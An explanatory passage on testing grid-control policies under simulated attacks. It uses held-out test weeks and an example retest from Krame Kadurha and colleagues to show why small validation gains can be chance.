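Even a rule that sounds harmless needs this check. In the same tests, a controller that only reconnected lines completed 92 scenarios, while the do-nothing baseline completed 152. Reconnecting a line exposed its region to attack again, and the number of attacks nearly tripled.

The tester decides between the old and new controllers by running each once on an untouched set, with the same weeks and seeds. The set has to be large enough to support the decision. Krame Kadurha and colleagues built an automatic retest that used ten weeks of training data to compare two choices of which lines to keep disconnected. During the validation phase, the alternative scored 16.5 points higher on those weeks and replaced the original, but the change improved the score on the 208 validation weeks by only 0.78 points, which could easily be chance. When the retest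 ran again in the final phase, the alternative scored 4.2 points lower, and the original stayed in place.

If the new controller fails on the untouched set, the team can study those failures and try another repair. The set then becomes part of the validation data, so the next final test requires new weeks of data.
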